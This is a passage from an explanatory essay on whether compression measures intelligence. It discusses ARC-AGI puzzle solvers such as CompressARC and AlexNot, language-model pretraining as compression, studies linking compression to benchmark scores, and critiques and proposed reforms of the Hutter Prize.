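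So the best-known critic of compression as intelligence also relies on the length of the shortest program, and his measure has the same problems. Gurevich shows that the dependence on the programming language is worse here, because adding a constant to two lengths can completely change their ratio, even though it leaves their difference unchanged. Suppose that in one language the numerator is 1 bit and the denominator is 100, which gives a ratio of 1/100. In another language, every complexity might be a million bits higher. The ratio is then 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, and a task that needed almost no generalization now needs nearly as much as possible.

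A language that adds a million bits to everything is as contrived as the dogmatic prior, and Gurevich agrees that one could in principle fix a sensible language and keep to it. Gurevich concludes that Chollet's formulas prove nothing and are best read as inspiration, and that his idea doesn't depend on them. That is fair, but Hutter's supporters defend Kolmogorov complexity and AIXI in the same way. If that defence works for Chollet's theory, then uncomputability is no reason to prefer either theory, and they have to be compared on the practical tests.

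### Solving unfamiliar puzzles by compressing them

Chollet's practical test is ARC-AGI. Each puzzle in its first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, such as "move every object one square to the right", and the rules use only basic ideas like counting, movement and shape. If Chollet is right that compressing past examples is poor preparation for new ones, a program that only compresses past examples should do badly.

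Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, built such a program, CompressARC, and cite the Hutter Prize as their original inspiration. For each puzzle, it trains a neural network of 76,000 weights from scratch on that puzzle alone. The network turns random numbers into a full set of grids, including the missing answer. Training minimises the sum of two code lengths, one for specifying the random numbers and one for correcting the errors in the known grids. The missing grid adds nothing to this sum, so the network can fill it in any way. Liao and Gu hope that the shortest description of the known grids will also produce the right answer.

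After 2,000 training steps, or about 20 minutes per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version. An ordinary image network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75%. In one puzzle, the rule was to colour boxes by their direction from the centre. Liao and Gu examined the trained system and found that its stored information consisted of the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would explain the rule.

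This is good evidence against the strong form of Chollet's claim, but the result doesn't come from compression alone. Liao and Gu designed the network by hand, with help from the training puzzles, so that rotating a grid or swapping its colours makes no difference, and they call the design "heavily engineered". The quantity they minimise also leaves out the network's weights. At one byte each, the weights would take 76 KB, while a 30-by-30 grid in ten colours needs at most 374 bytes, so the full description is much longer than the puzzle.

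CompressARC also left 80% of the puzzles unsolved. For instance, it can continue a pattern for a short distance but not a long one. A brute-force search through possible rules had scored 40% on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reached 44% on the public set with a small network that also starts untrained but learns from all the puzzles together, with the test answers hidden. The same network scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, which dropped puzzles that brute force could solve and whose puzzles usually combine two or more rules.

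Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes AlexNot, which uses no neural network. AlexNot looks for short programs that reproduce the example grids and scores each one on its errors and complexity. An evolutionary search changes the programs, and built-in pattern-matchers suggest promising changes. AlexNot keeps a weighted collection of candidate programs instead of only the best one, much as Solomonoff induction does. A person can read every program it finds.

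It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Case and Danger credit more than compression. As their title suggests, the program uses compression to judge which explanations are good, but it needs search and pattern-matching to find them.

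AlexNot's solo score was on a par with those of the top three contest entries of 2025, but scores have risen quickly since then. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the results released on December 4, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. CompressARC and AlexNot are therefore evidence that seeking short descriptions can solve some unfamiliar problems with very little data, but not that it is the best way to solve them.

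Both systems also had the easier half of the problem, because someone else had chosen their examples. ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 version, consists of games with no stated rules or goal. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that the player sees only a grid and a list of legal actions, and is scored by comparing the number of actions used with the number people need on their first attempt. A perfect description of the game so far doesn't determine which action to try next. Case and Danger offer only a design sketch for this version. The system that Zeng and colleagues built around existing language models writes each game's mechanism as a program, checks it against what has happened, and uses it to plan moves.

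## Has the success of language models proved Hutter right?

The language models that now play ARC-AGI-3's games were first trained only to predict text, which amounts to learning to compress it. When Hutter launched the prize in 2006, no program could hold a convincing conversation. Many that began with this training now can, so Hutter's supporters can reasonably say that he anticipated this. But their success is much stronger evidence for his view that good prediction requires understanding than for judging intelligence by the size of one compressed file.

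### Training a language model shortens a code

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to give a higher probability to each next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. This reduces the loss, which is the average of −log2 p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to each token. Greene points out that the loss equals the code length divided by the number of tokens. Lowering it by 0.1 bits on a trillion tokens shortens the code by 12.5 GB, even if nobody writes out the compressed file.

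Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that getting better at predicting text must eventually lead to understanding. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) retells his example of a detective story that names the culprit at the end. A model that knows only which words tend to go together might guess the butler. To give the right name a high probability, a model has to keep track of the facts, lies and motives. If it considers eight suspects equally likely, encoding the name takes 3 bits. If it is 90% sure of the right name, encoding it takes only about 0.15 bits.

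Delétang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that a text model's predictions can also be used to compress images and sound. They tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text, on small pieces of photographs and recorded speech. They rewrote the raw bytes as text characters, then used the model's predictions to compress them by arithmetic coding.

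| Data | Chinchilla (share of original size) | Specialised compressor |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 43.4% | 58.5% (PNG) |
| Speech | 16.4% | 30.3% (FLAC) |

This is good evidence that Chinchilla had learned something more general than English, because its weights stayed fixed and it had to pick up the patterns in pixels and sound from the data it was compressing. But the figures don't include the size of the model. At two bytes each, its weights take up 140 GB, and each test set held about a gigabyte, so including the weights makes the compressed result about 140 times as large as the original data.

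In July 2026 Greene ran a similar test, comparing the newer Qwen3 models with zstd, an ordinary file compressor, on three texts. Two of the texts, a sample of 2026 news and a papal encyclical from May 2026, appeared a year after the models' release, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. The third was *Finnegans Wake*, James Joyce's novel in a largely invented language. The figures are in bits per byte, and the model names give the number of weights in billions.

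| Compressor | 2026 news | Encyclical | *Finnegans Wake* |
|---|---|---|---|
| zstd | 2.47 | 2.38 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.87 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, weights counted | 4,801 | 20,080 | 3,453 |
| Qwen3-14B, weights counted | 112,001 | 468,522 | 80,521 |

Counting the weights reverses the ranking. Greene estimates that the smaller model would need about 2.88 GB of similar news to overtake zstd. By the same arithmetic, the larger model would need about 60 GB to overtake zstd and about 530 GB to overtake the smaller model. In a contest on one gigabyte of news, zstd would therefore win, even though nobody considers it the most intelligent of the three.

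On 10 TB of similar news, however, the larger model would produce about 750 GB of compressed text, and its 14 GB of weights would add only 2%. Counting a model's size is reasonable at the scale on which these models train, but with only a gigabyte of text, the weights are far larger than the compressed output.

### Do better compressors score higher on tests?

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared about 30 public language models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They also measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress text from the same area, such as mathematical papers for the mathematics tests. Average scores rose almost in a straight line as the number of bits fell, with a correlation of about −0.95, where −1 would be a perfect line.

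Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, re-examined this result for programming. When they tried newer coding models on the Python tests that Huang and colleagues had used, they found no clear correlation. They then built a broader test of writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several programming languages, and gave it to models from nine families with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. They measured compression on 17 million characters from GitHub projects started between May and November 2024, after the models' training data ended.

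This time the relationship was strong but curved. Bits per character correlated at −0.956 with the logarithm of the score, and the curve's typical error was 0.057, compared with 0.115 for a straight line. On this curve, each equal reduction in bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor. If a reduction of 0.05 raised a score from 20% to 30%, another 0.05 would raise it to 45%. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier straight line was one end of this curve. But the curve must also stop fitting at some point, because no score can exceed 100%.

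The fit was looser for individual kinds of task, especially repairing code, and poor for the database language SQL. Xuyang and colleagues say the fit isn't yet accurate enough to calculate a model's score from its compression.

Even a perfect correlation between compression and test scores wouldn't make compression the measure of intelligence. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Among language models, more weights and more training data improve both compression and test scores, so the two could rise together without being the same thing.

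A better test is to change either compression or benchmark performance and see whether the other changes too. Xuyang and colleagues did half of this when they gave every model brief extra training in how to format its answers. On one benchmark, the training reduced the small model StarCoder2-3B's empty answers from 136 to one. They designed the training to add no new knowledge, so the model presumably compressed code about as well as before, although it did far better on the benchmark.

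The correlation is also much less convincing across different kinds of program. A smaller version of Chinchilla, with a billion weights, and the Hutter Prize record holder, fx2-cmix, both compress enwik9 to about 11% of its size, if Chinchilla's weights are left out. Yet nobody would expect the two to do equally well on a mathematics test. fx2-cmix learns from the whole file as it goes and has special rules for Wikipedia's tables and links, while Chinchilla processed only about 2,000 characters at a time and relied on what it had learned in training.

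### What else the models needed

Queloz and Beckmann describe learning as an attempt to make this sum small:

L(D|M) + λL(M)

This is the two-part code for the data D, except that λ sets how much the model's length matters. The Hutter Prize sets λ at 1. Developers of language models set it close to 0 during pretraining, since their main concern about size is that larger models cost more to run. They also train on far more text, which Conklin (2026), in *i am, myself, a lossy compression*, puts at tens of terabytes, or tens of thousands of times the size of enwik9.

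Hutter's supporters have a good answer to the objection that language models are too large to count as compressors. In online compression, learned weights don't count toward the compressed size, so a pretraining run that reads each passage once is a legitimate compressor of its own training text, however large the model. But this success is at compressing tens of terabytes, which is a very different task from the one the prize sets.

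Leading models also get much of their ability after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and its weights are adjusted to make successful attempts more likely. Many models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Neither method is designed to compress existing text better, but the ARC Prize Foundation's results from December 2024 and January 2025 show that together they greatly improved scores on ARC-AGI-1.

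| Model | Trained to reason at length | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 15.8% |
| o3 (preview) | Yes | 75.7% |

All of these models had training beyond pretraining, since even GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were also trained to follow instructions. The DeepSeek pair is the fairest comparison because both models were built from the same pretrained network. They therefore started with the same ability to compress text, yet R1 scored more than twice as high as V3. The o3 result is more impressive but harder to interpret, because OpenAI trained the model on some of the public ARC-AGI puzzles.

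Scores on the later versions have since risen too. Faisal reports that the winning contest score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24.03% in 2025, the year before Chen's 91.25%. On ARC-AGI-3, the company Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.56%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, though only with a special test setup. Faisal attributes the progress to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt during the test, both of which differ from getting better at predicting ordinary text.

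Pretraining still matters, because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, and an untrained network would almost never produce one. Hutter also didn't say that prediction was enough for an agent. A pretrained model that learns from rewards and thinks before it acts loosely resembles AIXI, though it doesn't consider every possible program as AIXI does. Still, the combination that worked is closer to Hutter's theory of agents than to his contest.

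### What does a language model compress?

Conklin argues that pretraining is lossy compression, like saving a photo as a JPEG that takes up 3 MB instead of 25 and looks the same. Greene's figures support this. If 10 TB of news takes about 750 GB to encode exactly, 14 GB of weights can't hold all of it, so training has to discard most of the detail.

According to Conklin, a language model discards what doesn't help it predict the text that follows, much as JPEG discards what the human eye wouldn't notice. Conklin thinks this forgetting also lets a model generalise, because the model groups similar cases together and can then relate a new case to them. *Learning is Forgetting*, the 2026 conference paper behind Conklin's essay, reports that pretraining brings models close to the theoretical limit for this kind of compression.

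The weights are a lossy summary of the text, but adding corrections that encode everything the model failed to predict makes the compression lossless, as the prize requires. In the 10 TB example, the summary makes up 2% of the total and the corrections make up 98%, although the summary is the part that anyone would want to use. A better summary shortens the corrections, so the total size still partly reflects the summary's quality.

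Queloz and Beckmann raise a more serious difficulty, which is that compression alone "underdetermines what is understood". Johannes Kepler condensed Tycho Brahe's two decades of planetary observations into three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's records by abbreviating recurring words, but only Kepler's laws would help predict where Venus will be next month.

A language model may have learned the structure of the world that the text describes, or only the structure of the text. Queloz and Beckmann treat the difference as one of degree. A model that has learned English grammar has learned something much deeper than one that counts short sequences of words, even though both have learned only about language. They also expect models trained purely for accuracy to develop "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated for anyone to explain or teach.

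Greene's tests can't show how much of the world a model understands. The 2026 news contained facts that the models had never seen, but it was written in familiar English, so a model could save many bits just by knowing the language. Testing its understanding requires questions whose answers depend on the subject itself, such as the position of Venus on a date that isn't in the catalogue. A total file size doesn't separate how well the model predicts those answers from how well it predicts the rest of the text.

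### Did the prize help?

Even if language models support Hutter's idea, his contest seems to have contributed little to them. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* (2026), an essay on the website of the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, says that 20 years of the prize have had "almost no visible influence on mainstream AI". Gwern compares the winning programs to the demo scene, a hobby in which programmers fit elaborate graphics into tiny files, and thinks the contest's most lasting contribution may be giving other researchers convenient test files, enwik8 and enwik9. This assessment is slightly harsh, since Liao and Gu credit the prize with inspiring CompressARC, but CompressARC is a small research project, and the leading models were not developed from it.

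Gwern blames the charge for program size. Suppose that a new model is 1 TB larger than an old one and saves 0.01 bits on every byte of text. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the extra size pays for itself after

8 × 10^12 / 0.01 = 8 × 10^14 bytes,

or 800 TB of text. On enwik9, an entry that stored a model larger than the current record of 110.8 MB couldn't win even if the model predicted the whole file perfectly.

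This is a strong argument about models like GPT-5, but it doesn't apply to every neural network. The program tufazip, by He, avoids most of the added size through online compression. Its 4.33 MB starting point comes from a smaller network with two trained layers, which the program copies to fill all twelve layers of the full network. The copies then learn separately.

The result, 105.4 MB, is 4.9% below the prize record. Under the prize's rules the lead would be much smaller, because the stored starting point would count in both the compressor and the archive. That would bring the total to about 109.7 MB, or roughly 1% below the record, which is the minimum for an award. A slightly better version could still win on size, but the computing limits exclude tufazip completely, because it needs about a week on two GPUs to compress the file and, as Downing reports, just as long to decompress it.

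Mahoney's table from March 2026 also suggests that computing is the tighter limit for programs that learn as they go. Only two programs ranked above fx2-cmix. One was nncp, a Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that Fabrice Bellard designed to run on a GPU. Its decompressor is only 0.63 MB, so even if that size were counted twice, nncp would beat the prize record by 2.6% and earn about €13,100. The other was cmix v21, which took about a week and used 31 GB of memory, three times what the prize allows.

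Relaxing the hardware limits would let these programs compete, but not a model like GPT-5. A program that learns as it compresses gets nearly all its knowledge from enwik9, while GPT-5 learned from a vastly larger body of text, and storing that knowledge would add to the size of its entry.

It is unclear where tufazip now ranks on Mahoney's benchmark. It would have led the March table. Mahoney describes it as second when it entered on 7 September 2026, and as the best entry that uses only a neural network. Downing reported in November that a dozen hybrid programs, which combine several kinds of predictor, could beat it. These accounts could all be true if other programs improved quickly during the year.

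Gwern's solution is to stop counting a program's size in its score and to test it on text written after it was submitted. Contestants would train on a public copy of Wikipedia and submit a frozen program. The organisers would then run it regularly, perhaps every month, on a fixed amount of hardware, and score how well it predicted the edits people had made since. Contestants couldn't hide the answers in their programs, because the edits wouldn't exist yet when they submitted them.

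Each program would also receive the current champion's predictions and earn credit only for improving on them. If the champion gave the correct next word a probability of 1/4 and a new program gave it 1/2, the new program would gain one bit. A copy of the champion would gain nothing. Gwern hopes this would reward new ideas more than size, although a larger model might still win by making fewer mistakes.

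Such a contest would be a much better test of the models people use, and contestants could no longer tune their programs to one familiar file. But future edits depend on deaths and election results that no program can reliably foresee, so the score would be very noisy. Programs from different years would also be hard to compare, because later ones could have trained on the earlier answers. And since almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, a contestant could make a prediction correct by making the edit themselves.
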